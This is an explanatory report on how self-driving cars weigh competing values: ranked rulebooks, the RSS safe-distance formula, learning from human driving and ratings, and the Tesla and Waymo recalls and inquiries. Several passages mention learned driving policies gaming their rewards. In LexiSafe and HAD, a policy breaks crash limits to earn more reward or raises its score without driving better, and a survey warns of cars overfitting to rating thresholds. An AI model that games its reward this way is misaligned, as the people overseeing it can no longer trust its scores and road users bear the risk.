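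In a rulebook, one rule may have strict priority over another, the two may tie, or they may be incomparable, meaning that the rulebook leaves their relative priority unspecified. A path is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, it does better on some higher-ranking rule.

Censi and colleagues illustrate this with a car that has an obstacle in its lane and four possible paths.

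| Path | Blocked by the obstacle | Leaves the lane | Too close to the obstacle | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a*: carry on until blocked | yes | no | yes | shortest |
| *b*: squeeze past inside the lane | no | no | yes | longer than *a* |
| *c*: leave the lane | no | yes | no | longer than *b* |
| *d*: leave the lane on a longer path | no | yes | no | longest |

Getting past the obstacle has the highest priority and a short path the lowest. Keeping to the lane and keeping clear of the obstacle come in between and are not ranked against each other. Path *a* is worse than all the others because it is the only one that breaks the top rule. Path *c* is better than path *d* because it is shorter and otherwise the same. This leaves *b* and *c*. Path *b* keeps to the lane better than *c* but passes closer to the obstacle, and no higher rule separates them, so the rulebook permits either.

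To settle this, someone has to rank lane-keeping against clearance. If lane-keeping ranks higher, the car squeezes past on path *b*, and if clearance does, it leaves the lane on path *c*. Ideally, Censi and colleagues want national regulations, based on public debate, to set such priorities and developers to resolve whatever the regulations leave open. A country could start from an international rulebook and add its own rules at the bottom without disturbing the order above them.

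Designers may merge two tied rules into one weighted sum, but they may not do this with incomparable rules, which the rulebook does not rank against each other. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) notes that an ordinary weighted sum is equivalent to a rulebook in which every rule ties. Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, gives the safety of property and the safety of animals as an example of incomparable rules. A regulator who agreed with the German ethics commission that animals come before property could add that priority without changing the rest of the rulebook.

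Ranking makes mistakes easier to find, because an engineer can name the rule that decided between two paths. In *ScenicRules*, Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026) describe a Waymo car that swerved, almost into the oncoming lane, to avoid a scooter rider who had fallen in front of it. They contrast it with a Tesla that drove into the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle, which they interpret as putting comfort above staying on the correct side of the road. A deep puddle can also be dangerous, though, so avoiding it may have been more reasonable than it looks. Waymo recalled software because of a fault that let cars pass stopped school buses, and this may also be a case of good rules ranked in the wrong order.

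The rules still need formulas, and the choice of formula can change the result. Chang and colleagues wrote formulas for 19 driving rules, including several about keeping clear of other vehicles. If a clearance formula counts only the worst moment, a car that once passes very close to a van scores worse than one that stays slightly too close to traffic for the whole trip. If the formula adds up every moment, the second car may score worse. The researchers compared their rulebook with a public dataset of people's preferences between driving paths, and the two agreed well.

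### When a trivial gain beats a large loss

Under strict priority, no improvement on a lower rule can make up for even the slightest loss on a higher one. Suppose a car should keep 1 metre from parked cars, and this rule ranks above arriving on time. If one path leaves 89 centimetres and another leaves 90 but takes twenty minutes longer, a planner that follows the ranking takes the slower path to gain one centimetre.

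The same thing can happen with more serious rules. In another of Censi and colleagues' examples, avoiding collisions that would be the car's own fault ranks above avoiding collisions that other people cause, so the car hits an obstacle in its lane instead of swerving into an oncoming vehicle. This seems right, but taken literally, the ranking would also have the car accept a fatal crash that someone else caused rather than scrape a bumper through its own fault.

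Wongpiromsarn's remedy is to give each rule a threshold. The planner treats all paths below it as equally good on that rule, so lower-ranked rules can decide between them. A worked example shows how much depends on the threshold. A car is travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h), and some people are walking on the pavement 25 metres ahead.

| Response | Probability of hitting someone | Impact speed (metres per second) | Cost on lower rules |
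|---|---|---|---|
| Keep going | 1 in 1,000 | 15 | none |
| Slow down gently | 1 in 100 | about 13 | slightly slower traffic |
| Brake hard to a stop | 0 | none | blocked traffic, discomfort |
| Keep going, but move over 1 metre | 0 | none | leaves its lane position |

Slowing down gently makes a collision ten times as likely in this example, because some pedestrians think the car is giving way and step out. Avoiding collisions is the top rule, followed by lane-keeping, with traffic flow and comfort at the bottom. If the designers allow no collision risk and no departure from the lane, the car has to brake hard to a stop every time it passes such a group, which would be intolerable for the passengers and anyone driving behind.

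The car keeps going if its designers tolerate a 1-in-1,000 chance of a collision, and moves over if they tolerate no chance of a collision but allow 1 metre of sideways movement. It can even end up slowing down gently, for instance if they consider only the worst case and regard hitting a pedestrian at 14 metres per second as acceptable but at 15 as unacceptable. Hardly anyone would defend that last choice, but it is mathematically allowed.

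Wongpiromsarn concludes that no path is best for everyone. The probabilities are illustrative. A tolerance of 1 in 1,000 would be far too high in practice, because a fleet that passed 10,000 such groups a day would hit about ten people daily. Such a threshold prevents absurd sacrifices for tiny gains, but choosing it is as much a value judgement as choosing a weight.

### Ranked rules in cars that learn

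Several research teams applied ranking to learned planners in 2026. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) trains a car to cross junctions without traffic lights using five goals, ranked in this order: avoiding crashes and staying on the road, reducing risk, keeping to the lane, making progress, and comfort. Because reducing risk ranks above making progress, the car can't make up for a near miss by getting ahead.

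*LexiSafe* (2026) compares two rankings, one that puts limits on crashes before limits on speed and one that puts speed first. The learned policy met whichever limit ranked higher before working on anything else. This is reassuring about the method, but it also means that the car will learn a bad order as reliably as a good one. When the researchers gave crashes a low weight instead of ranking them, the policy frequently broke the crash limit to earn more reward.

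Other recent systems still combine all their objectives into one number. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, describes the usual training goal this way. According to *HAD* (2026), a single combined reward may lead to reward hacking, in which the network learns to raise its score without driving better. *HAD* therefore calculates a separate reward for each safety measure, but it then adds these up using fixed weights.

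*Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* (November 2026) gives a planned movement +1 for each relevant traffic rule it satisfies and −1 for each it breaks, then averages the scores and adds a small bonus for compliance. A movement that satisfies three rules and breaks one averages 0.5 whichever rule it breaks, so the average doesn't distinguish a minor offence from a dangerous one.

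Computation may be one reason ranking has not spread faster. Wongpiromsarn points out that existing algorithms for planning with rulebooks work only when violations add up along the path and the planner considers average outcomes. Designers who care most about the worst case need methods that take more computation.

### A formula for a safe distance

Whether engineers use weights or ranks, they need a definition of "too close". In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed one that they could use in proofs. They worked at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, and called their model Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). It starts from five common-sense rules: don't hit anyone from behind, don't cut in recklessly, don't take the right of way when others haven't given it, be careful where you can't see well, and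 avoid an accident if you can without causing another.

The model then turns these rules into physics. For a car following another in the same lane, the minimum safe distance is

*d* = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)² / 2*b* − *u*² / 2*B*

or zero if the result is negative. Here *v* is the speed of the car behind and *u* that of the car in front. The response time *ρ* is how long the car behind takes to start braking, and *a* is the most it might accelerate in that time. It then brakes at a rate of at least *b*, while the car in front brakes at a rate of at most *B*. The first two terms are the distance the car behind covers before it brakes, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the braking distance of the car in front.

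Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, quotes sample values of 0.3 seconds for *ρ* and 2, 4 and 8 metres per second squared for *a*, *b* and *B*. If both cars travel at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), the distance is 6 + 0.09 + 53.05 − 25, or about 34 metres, a little less than the 40 metres a driver would leave under the two-second rule.

When the gap becomes smaller than this, the car behind must start braking within the response time, at a rate of at least *b*. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that it will then never hit the car in front, provided that car brakes no harder than *B* and doesn't reverse. They also prove that if all cars obeyed the full set of rules, there would be no collisions. If there is a collision, whoever broke the rules is responsible.

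The proof does not show what *B* should be. If the car assumes the one in front can brake at only 6 metres per second squared, the required distance falls to 26 metres. If it assumes the car in front could stop instantly, the distance rises to 59 metres and traffic slows badly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want regulators to set these values. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes RSS as a line between acceptable, assertive driving and unacceptable, aggressive driving, and points out that the line depends on what a particular society accepts.

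A company can use RSS without rewriting its planner. Hasuo describes a design in which the ordinary planner drives while the RSS conditions hold, and a simpler controller takes over and brakes when the car is about to violate them. Any gap above 34 metres counts as safe, so RSS also avoids the worst effect of strict priority, which is sacrificing passengers' comfort to gain one more metre.

The guarantee depends on physical assumptions that real roads often break. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, list ice, steep hills, curves, worn brakes and the unknown tyres of the car in front. If the car behind is on packed snow and can brake at only 2 metres per second squared, while the car in front has reached a cleared stretch and can brake at 8, the required distance is 87 metres. A car that always assumed such conditions would leave gaps few passengers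 would put up with. Koopman and his colleagues suggest dividing the car's operating conditions into many small sets, each with its own limits. *VLM-CASE* (2026) instead adjusts the formula for road grip and adds distance when the car can't see well.

Koopman and colleagues also found a gap in the original formula. If the car behind has the better brakes, the formula may correctly show it stopping further back than the car in front, even though the two would collide before either had stopped. They added a condition for this case.

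RSS also depends on perception. As *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) points out, a car that fails to detect the vehicle ahead can't be guaranteed to avoid it. Each type of situation needs its own rule and proof, and Hasuo expects a complete set to take an enormous effort. Where no rule exists yet, the car relies on its ordinary planner, without a proof of safety.

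The values RSS leaves out matter more for alignment. It does not cover comfort or progress, and it covers little of courtesy beyond the right of way. It sets a minimum distance from a cyclist but does not favor leaving more, and it does not specify how to divide the remaining risk between the cyclist and the passenger. Its treatment of blame can also seem unfair. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) objects that, under RSS, a car that helps other road users by departing from the prescribed response would still be held responsible for a collision.

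### Priorities that depend on the situation

A fixed ranking also can't adjust to the purpose of a trip. AIhub's *Designing value-aligned autonomous vehicles* (2025) gives the example of a passenger who cares more about arriving on time than saving energy on the way to an important meeting, but might prefer to save energy on a leisure trip.

*Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity* (Rakow, Collenette and colleagues, 2025) sets out the group's full proposal. Besides the usual limits on roads and weather, its "value-aligned operational design domain" specifies which goals the car may trade off by itself, any priorities among them, and when it must hand the decision to someone else.

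In their example, a car on a motorway may choose for itself between lower emissions, a shorter trip and smoother traffic. It can enter this domain only if it does not plan to leave the motorway within the next 60 seconds. The driver has agreed to a trip up to 20% longer, so a 50-minute trip may take an hour. If the car becomes 85% confident that the trip will take longer than that, it asks the driver what to do. If it becomes 70% confident that it must leave the motorway within 30 seconds, it hands over control.

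Unlike a cost function or an ordinary rulebook, the proposal lets designers record which trade-offs a car may make without asking. So far it is a design without test results, and Rakow and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet define what it means for a car to uphold a value. They offer a quota as one approximation, such as putting the environment ahead of efficiency for more than half the distance. A car could meet this quota by saving energy on the easy stretches and ignoring the environment everywhere else, much as the simulated cars in Knox and colleagues' review could satisfy their rewards by driving badly.

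Handing over a decision also takes time. The AIhub article opens with a dog running into the road. The car has a fraction of a second to choose between swerving towards an oncoming car, hitting a roadside barrier and injuring the dog. Nobody could answer a question from the car that quickly. Rakow and colleagues require the car to prepare a fallback manoeuvre in case no answer arrives in time. In the dog example, the designers would have to choose that manoeuvre before the car left the factory.

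## Learning behaviour from human drivers

Engineers who write every cost function and rule by hand can't anticipate every situation the car will encounter. Dorsa Sadigh, who studies human-robot interaction at Stanford, told Quanta Magazine that anyone asked what a self-driving car should do would answer "collision avoidance", but that people also have many other preferences. An extremely careful car goes too slowly and brakes so often that its passengers feel sick. In San Francisco, Sadigh has often been stuck behind a self-driving car that had stopped for something like a plastic bag blowing in the wind.

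Human drivers can handle a plastic bag in the road without a rule for it, and companies can record vast amounts of human driving. They can train software to copy drivers' movements, to work out what the drivers were trying to achieve, or to drive in ways that people rate highly. The choice of method affects what the car learns, because people don't always drive as they would like others to drive, or as the law requires.

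### Copying the path

In imitation learning, a network receives a scene as the driver faced it and predicts the driver's next movements. Training increases the probability that the network assigns to the recorded movements. Researchers often measure success by the average displacement error, the distance between the predicted and recorded positions, averaged over the next few seconds.

Distance from the human driver's path is a crude measure of good driving. Suppose a driver passes a cyclist with 1.5 metres to spare. Predicted paths that leave 1 metre and 2 metres get the same error, since both are half a metre off, but the cyclist would much prefer the second. Or suppose the driver steered left around a box in the road. A network that passes the box just as safely on the right gets a larger error than one that drives straight into it.

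Xu, Jerfel and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Waymo, make a similar criticism in *VL-DPO*. They argue that imitation training favours moment-to-moment accuracy and can neglect things people value, such as yielding to pedestrians and keeping a safe gap.

Small mistakes can also take the car into positions the human driver never got into, where the recordings don't show how to recover. A network learns bad habits as readily as good ones. If most drivers in the recordings roll through stop signs, the most accurate prediction is a rolling stop. Engineers can delete those recordings, but then they are again choosing a standard of driving.

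### Inferring what the driver wanted

Inverse reinforcement learning searches for the cost function that best explains observed behaviour. Stuart Russell developed the approach in 1998, according to Quanta Magazine. A planner can then apply the inferred costs in situations that nobody recorded.

A simple example has only two costs: 1 for each second of delay, and an unknown weight *w* for each metre by which the car's gap to a cyclist falls short of 1.5 metres. One day a driver could pass immediately with a gap of 1 metre, but waits 8 seconds for a wider one. If she is minimising her costs, 8 must be less than 0.5*w*, so *w* is more than 16. Another day she accepts the 1-metre gap because the wait would be 20 seconds, so *w* is less than 40. More observations would narrow the range further.

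The calculation assumes that she meant to do what she did. If she waited the first time because she was adjusting the radio, her wait is no evidence that she cares about cyclists. She may also have waited because the centre line was solid, a factor the formula leaves out. And if she often passes too close because she misjudges distances, the software will underestimate how much she cares about cyclists. Russell told Quanta Magazine that human behaviour is so far from rational that it could be very hard to reconstruct people's true preferences from it. Those preferences also change with mood and circumstances.

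More observations help when the behaviour is ambiguous. A robot in Scott Niekum's laboratory at the University of Texas at Austin watched someone put a fork to the left of a plate, and at first it couldn't tell whether forks always go to the left of plates or always on that spot on the table. A few more demonstrations resolved the ambiguity, but they would not have helped if everyone had made the same mistake. Niekum's group therefore also tried ranking demonstrations from worst to best. Someone has to do the ranking, but the software can then identify what happens more often as the demonstrations improve and learn to do the task better than any of the people it watched.

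A car that plans from inferred preferences may also do things no driver showed it. Quanta Magazine describes self-driving cars that began backing up a little at four-way stops to signal human drivers to go ahead. This could endanger a cyclist waiting behind the car.

### Asking people to rate the driving

Preference learning trains a machine on people's judgements of which behaviour is better. The best-documented ratings for driving come from Waymo. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a public collection of 4,021 clips, each 20 seconds long. The clips show situations that make up less than 0.03% of ordinary driving, such as construction zones, animals on the road and cyclists losing control.

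Trained raters first found the moment in each clip when the car had to make an important decision. A computer model proposed up to 64 paths for the next five seconds, and software reduced these to a varied set of usually fewer than 12. The raters picked three paths, at least one of which had to be good driving, and scored each from 0 to 10. Waymo has released these scores for 479 clips, or 1,437 paths.

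Each path starts with 10 points. It loses 2 for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for unnecessary braking or inefficiency. Raters may deduct more for several faults at once. These deductions are hand-set weights like those in a cost function, but the raters have watched the scene they are scoring. Taken literally, the deductions give 8 points both to a path whose only fault is breaking a traffic law and to a lawful path that brakes unnecessarily and makes slow progress. A path whose only fault is a near miss also gets 8, although the researchers treat 6 as the minimum for a safe path. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, warns that such labels depend on the instructions to raters and on how researchers frame the scenario.

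To test a driving model, Waymo compares the model's path with the three rated paths. If it is close enough to one of them, it gets the same score. At 40 km/h or more, it must be within 1 metre sideways and 4 metres along the road after three seconds, with somewhat wider limits after five. Beyond those limits the score drops quickly, though never below 4. So if the raters gave 10 points to a path that passes a cyclist at 1.5 metres, a model that passes at 60 centimetres can also get 10. The score is therefore a much better measure of whether the car chose the right manoeuvre than of whether it left enough room.

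Xu, Lin and colleagues compared this score with average displacement error for 19 submitted models and found only "a mild positive correlation" between doing well on one and on the other. WayNet's paths were among the closest to the reference path, but raters scored it lower than most models. HMVLM showed the reverse pattern. Some of the recorded paths also come from Waymo's cars driving themselves, not from human drivers.

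### Models trained on preferences

*VL-DPO* tested whether an AI model could replace the raters. A driving network trained by imitation proposed 12 paths for each scene. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model from Google, received camera images and an overhead view of each path, reasoned step by step about the hazards, and picked one path as the best. Pairing that path with each of the others gave 11 pairs per scene.

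The researchers then trained the network with a method called direct preference optimisation. For each pair, training reduces the quantity

*L* = −log σ(*β* log(*p*/*p*₀) − *β* log(*q*/*q*₀))

where *p* and *q* are the probabilities that the network now gives to the chosen and the rejected path, and *p*₀ and *q*₀ are the probabilities it gave them before this training. The function σ(*x*) is 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), and *β* controls how far the network may move from its original behaviour. At the start *L* is 0.69. If *β* is 1 and the network doubles the probability of the chosen path and halves that of the rejected one, *L* falls to 0.22.

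| Training | Rater score |
|---|---|
| Imitation of recorded driving | 7.29 |
| The same, then the AI model's preferences | 7.44 |
| The same, then imitation of the raters' favourite paths | 7.84 |
| The same, with the raters' favourite paths and human preference pairs | 8.01 |
| The same, with the raters' favourite paths and the AI model's preferences | 8.16 |

Well over half of the improvement came from copying paths that people had rated highly, so better examples mattered more than the new training method. Training on the AI model's preferences then helped more than training on human ones. Xu, Jerfel and colleagues think this is because the AI model supplied 11 comparisons for each scene and the raters only three, and because human ratings can be noisy. The result is not good evidence that the AI model judges driving better than people do, because the paths it picked scored only about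 1% higher than those the network had already ranked most likely, and training on human pairs brought the network's paths closer to the raters' favourites.

In one of the researchers' examples, a jaywalking pedestrian has almost finished crossing. The networks trained only by imitation hold back, while the one trained on preferences moves on sooner, which they call more efficient and human-like.

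*DriveMA* (2026) scored 8.08 on Waymo's benchmark, ahead of all earlier methods in its comparison. Its score is not comparable with those of *VL-DPO*, whose network had different training data. *DriveMA*'s training included reinforcement learning on the 479 rated clips, with the rater score as the reward. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* warns that a model trained this way may overfit to the thresholds in the score. For example, a car could learn to pass cyclists at a distance of 60 centimetres because a wider gap would not raise its score.

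*Improving While Deployed* (2026) gets its preferences from drivers who supervise the software and sometimes take over. It treats the last six seconds before a takeover as driving to avoid, and the human's driving afterwards as an example to follow. Collecting this data takes little extra effort, since the drivers take over anyway. But some drivers take over because the car is about to hit someone, and others because they think it has waited too long for a pedestrian. If the training treats both kinds of takeover the same way, the car will learn from impatient drivers to give pedestrians less time.

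*Drive My Way* (2026) fits a driving model to one person's habits and instructions. This seems fine for how quickly the car accelerates on an empty road, but how closely it passes a cyclist also matters to the cyclist.

### Rolling stops

Drivers' habits, their wishes and the law conflict most clearly at stop signs. Many American drivers slow down at a stop sign without stopping, which is illegal. Cossette Drossler, who runs an accounting firm in San Francisco, told Bindley (2025), in *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, that she does this only when it is safe. She doesn't want to be behind a Waymo that stops completely in a quiet neighbourhood with nobody around, but she doesn't entirely trust the car to judge the risk either. A network that copied Drossler's driving would roll through the sign, while one trained on her wishes would have to satisfy both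 her dislike of needless stops and her doubts about the car's judgment.

Tesla once deliberately programmed its cars to copy the human habit of rolling through stop signs. The *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2022) that Tesla filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road-safety regulator, describes a "rolling stop" function released in October 2020. It let a car pass through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 miles per hour (9 km/h) if the car detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby and could see well enough, and if every road at the junction had a speed limit of 30 miles per hour or less. The driver also had to turn the function on, which Motor Authority says meant choosing the "Assertive" driving style over "Chill" or "Average".

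Tesla met the regulator twice in January 2022 and then agreed to disable the rolling-stop function in 53,822 cars. It did so through a software recall, which is a formal defect notice whose remedy is usually an update. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries from rolling stops.

The function was arguably safer than the habit it copied, because Tesla's conditions were probably stricter than those most human drivers apply. But the car could only check for people it had detected. A full stop gives it more time to detect someone it missed, and lets a person on the kerb see that the car has stopped before they step out.

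The rolling-stop function was easy to remove because engineers had written it as a separate feature with its own conditions. A network that learns rolling stops from recordings has no such feature to switch off, so engineers have to change the training data, retrain the network or add a check on its output. In 2023, Tesla recalled all 362,758 cars with its "Full Self-Driving" test software. Incomplete stops were again among the reasons, along with speeding and driving straight on from turn-only lanes (Fortune, 2023).

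### Faster styles and the federal inquiry

Tesla has continued to offer driving styles. In October 2025 it announced one called "Mad Max", which drives faster and changes lanes more often than its "Hurry" setting. People outside the car bear some of the risk of the quicker trip that the person choosing such a style gets.

The same month, the regulator opened an inquiry into traffic violations by Teslas with Full Self-Driving, covering about 2.9 million cars. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries but no deaths. Most reports concern cars that drove through red lights or entered oncoming lanes. In some of the red-light crashes, the car seems to have stopped completely and then driven on while the light was still red. Human drivers rarely do this, so imitation of ordinary drivers probably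 doesn't explain it. Several incidents happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla has since taken action.

Because the driver of a Tesla with this software remains legally responsible, the inquiry focuses on whether drivers get enough warning to intervene. The agency had 62 complaints by December 2025 (NHTSA, *Information Request ID PE25012-01*, 2025). It asked Tesla for a timeline of each crash and for the company's view on whether an attentive driver could have prevented the crash. NHTSA extended the deadline for parts of Tesla's answer to 23 February 2026, partly because the company still had 8,313 records to check by hand (NHTSA, 2026). Electrek reported in March that the inquiry was still running, as one of three concurrent federal investigations of the software. It is unclear whether the inquiry has progressed since.

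TechRadar's *'I wasn't driving'* reports that Tesla owners are getting speeding tickets for trips on which Full Self-Driving was in control. Tesla's robotaxis have no driver to fine, but in October 2026 the regulator, NHTSA, began considering a petition alleging that they exceed the speed limit in active school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) puts the fleet at about 1,000 vehicles. The petitioner's evidence is three videos, and the agency has yet to decide whether to investigate.

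Driving habits can also be wrong for the place. Johanna.be, a Belgian road-safety group, tested Full Self-Driving around Brussels. Sinkewicz (2026), in *Tesla Full Self-Driving repeatedly exceeded speed limits, attempted prohibited cyclist passes*, reports that the software exceeded the limit in most of the 30 km/h zones. Landymore (2026), in *Study Finds that FSD Drives like a Homicidal Maniac Around Cyclists*, adds that it averaged 44 km/h in 55% of those zones. On Belgian "cycle streets", where cars may not overtake bicycles, it repeatedly tried to overtake them, and the supervising driver had to stop it several times.

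The software otherwise behaved quite courteously towards cyclists and pedestrians, and often gave way when it didn't have to. It may have learned general courtesy from drivers in many places without learning a rule that applies on a few Belgian streets. Perception was part of the problem, since the display showed the wrong speed limit in 90% of the zones. But at least once, the car read a 30 km/h sign correctly and moments later continued at 50.

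### Waymo's cars become more assertive

Waymo's cars used to be known for driving politely. Bindley told NPR, in WHRO's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025), that a Waymo would reliably let the other driver go first at a four-way stop. During 2025 people in San Francisco noticed the cars becoming less polite. One Waymo set off from a four-way stop at the same time as the car beside it, without waiting its turn, and then changed lanes without signalling. In September police in San Bruno stopped another for an illegal U-turn, and a Waymo operator apologised over the car's speaker.

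Chris Ludwick, a senior director at Waymo, told Bindley that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". Ludwick said this was necessary to run more of them in San Francisco, because a car that is too passive disrupts traffic. Waymo's cars now cross a double yellow line to get round a stopped delivery truck, as human drivers do. The company denies any plan to bend the rules and says its cars are designed to stop fully at stop signs. It is unclear from these accounts whether Waymo's engineers changed the training data, the weights or some written rule.

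Jennifer Jeffries, a regular passenger, once spent several minutes stuck behind a double-parked car. She now rides Waymos downtown, though some of the gaps they take have startled her. While Marc Schreiber was on a crosswalk, a Waymo began accelerating as soon as he had passed the front of it. In the *VL-DPO* example, much the same behaviour, moving on promptly behind a pedestrian, counted as an improvement. Schreiber told Bindley he had preferred the cars when they followed traffic law strictly.

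### Local custom or the letter of the law

The main argument for matching local custom is that it makes a car predictable. A car that hesitates when everyone expects it to go can confuse people or get hit from behind. David Margines, another Waymo director, said that an assertive driver is "more predictable" and that driving more like humans had made the cars safer, according to SFist (2025), which had not seen the data. Waymo's claim of 91% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers doesn't show whether the change improved safety, because it covers 100 million miles of driving and doesn't separate the assertive cars from the earlier, more timid ones.

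Custom also keeps traffic moving. One car that always lets others go first is a small nuisance to the driver behind it, but a thousand such cars can delay people across a whole district, including some on buses or in ambulances.

The first argument for making self-driving cars follow traffic law exactly is accountability. If a company could defend an illegal turn as normal local driving, the police would have to prove what normal local driving is. A habit shared by a company's whole fleet, such as rolling through stop signs, also affects far more streets than the same habit in one driver.

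Pedestrians have a further reason to prefer that cars follow the law rather than local custom. Driving customs develop mostly among drivers, and pedestrians who lose out from them have little say. A blind person, a small child or a tourist may not know that local drivers don't always stop fully at stop signs, so a car that does is more predictable to them.

It seems right to let cars adopt customs that only settle who goes first, such as taking turns at a four-way stop, but not those that save the passenger a few seconds by making someone else less safe, such as rolling stops and speeding near a school. This distinction doesn't resolve Schreiber's case, since a car can frighten a pedestrian without breaking any law or hitting anyone. Ratings could help with such cases if they measured whether pedestrians felt safe. Waymo's raters deduct points for unnecessary braking and slow progress, but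 none of their five criteria covers this. A company could ask pedestrians to rate the driving too.

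## Handling rules that conflict or do not fit the situation

Every US state requires cars in both directions to stop when a school bus has stopped on a two-lane road without a median. Drivers break school-bus laws an estimated 42 million times a year, according to Education Week (2026), and in September 2025 Waymo's cars began breaking them too. Waymo says its cars drove on to get out of the bus's way, so they probably did not learn the behavior from human drivers.

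### School buses

Waymo explained the fault to the federal regulator in a recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The company had designed its cars not to hold up "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses, so a car that is blocking a bus should move. The cars also have to stop for a school bus and stay stopped while its red lights are flashing or its stop arm is out. Both rules are sensible, and they conflict only when a car calculates that it is blocking a school bus that is picking up or dropping off children.

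Waymo's cars had followed the first rule for some time without this problem. On 20 August 2025 the company released software with a new method for predicting other road users' intentions, and in mid-September it released the software widely. Cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus now sometimes calculated that they were blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the way.

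Perception seems to have worked, since the cars had recognised the bus and were giving way to it. The prediction was wrong, because a bus with its stop arm out isn't trying to move. The weighing of the two rules was also wrong, and must have been wrong before August, since even a car in a school bus's way should normally stay put while children may be crossing. Nobody had noticed because the older predictions had not brought the two rules into conflict.

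A change in prediction can expose an old error in how a car weighs its rules, as a simple model shows. Let *q* be the car's estimate of the probability that it is blocking the bus, *B* the penalty for blocking a priority vehicle and *S* the penalty for passing a stopped school bus. The car passes the bus if *q* × *B* is greater than *S*. If *B* is 100 and *S* is 20, the car passes when *q* is above 0.2. With these same penalties, it stays where it is if its prediction module estimates *q* at 0.05 but passes the bus if a different module estimates *q* at 0.4.

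Engineers could repair this by correcting the prediction, so that *q* falls below 0.2 again. They could also raise *S* above 100, so that the car stays even when it is certain it is in the way. If they corrected only the prediction, another software release could bring the fault back. Waymo changed the priorities. It told the regulator that the updated software no longer prioritizes moving out of the way over staying still for a school bus with its lights flashing or its arm out, and that the update included other improvements around school buses. It did not disclose whether it changed weights, ranked rules or a trained network, or whether it also corrected the prediction.

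In the first known case, on 22 September, a Waymo slowed to 5 miles per hour (8 km/h) for a school bus and then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. On the same date a Waymo passed a school bus in Atlanta, and a media report about it led NHTSA to open an investigation in October. That month Waymo's engineers found out why its cars were passing more school buses. On 30 October a company safety committee decided to send out a fix without waiting for the next regular release, and all the affected cars received it between 5 and 17 November. Waymo linked 12 police citations to the fault, the last on 14 November, while the fix was still going out.

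Waymo's Safety Board decided on 2 December to issue a recall, which the company filed on 10 December. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software. Officials in Texas had asked Waymo to suspend its service in school districts, but Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company refused because it thought the fix was enough. Austin's school district had documented 19 illegal passes, according to Michigan Public (2025). Waymo attributed 12 citations to the fault, so some of the 19 passes may have had another cause. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars passed more stopped buses after the fix, once because a human adviser had wrongly told the car that the bus's signals were off.

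No collisions resulted. Waymo argued that a car passing a bus could still detect and avoid people, and its Safety Board also considered how often human drivers pass buses illegally. Both defences are weak. Neither lidar nor a human driver can see a child running out from behind a bus until the last moment, which is why the law requires drivers to stop, not just look carefully. Human violations don't excuse the car's, because they are what the law is trying to prevent.

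### Slowing for a flood

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 miles per hour (64 km/h). It detected water that might be too deep to drive through, slowed down and kept going. Waymo reported this in a second recall, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which covers 3,791 vehicles that "may slow but not stop" for such water on faster roads.

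Waymo left the cause field on the regulator's form blank in both the flood filing and the earlier school-bus filing. In the school-bus filing it explained the mechanism under another heading, but the flood filing contains no such explanation. The flood filing shows that the car detected the water, which rules out the simplest failure of perception, and that the car did not stop.

The car may have misjudged the depth, which would be an error of perception, or wrongly predicted that it could get through at a lower speed. It may also have rated stopping on a fast road as worse than driving into the water, which would be an error of weighing. The defect is limited to faster roads, which is some evidence for this last explanation, because the danger of stopping depends on the speed limit but the depth of a flood doesn't. However, a faster car also has less time to stop after detecting the water,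 which could also explain why the defect is limited to those roads.

Stopping on such a road is dangerous. A following driver who is travelling at 40 miles per hour, takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 59 metres to stop, or 80 metres if rain reduces the braking to 3 metres per second squared. On a street with a limit of 25 miles per hour, the same driver needs 29 metres in the dry and 38 in the rain. It is therefore reasonable for a planner to give this danger some weight, but it should give more to the danger of driving into water of unknown depth, where the car may go out of control and anyone following would also be in danger.

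On the day of the incident, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to bar its cars from fast roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. This makes cars less likely to reach a flooded road, but one that does may behave as before. In *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), a letter of 11 May, NHTSA noted that the permanent remedy was still under development and told Waymo to send an amended report describing it. The recall covers systems dating back to March 2022, so the fleet may have had this flaw for four years.

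### Pulling over with a person under the car

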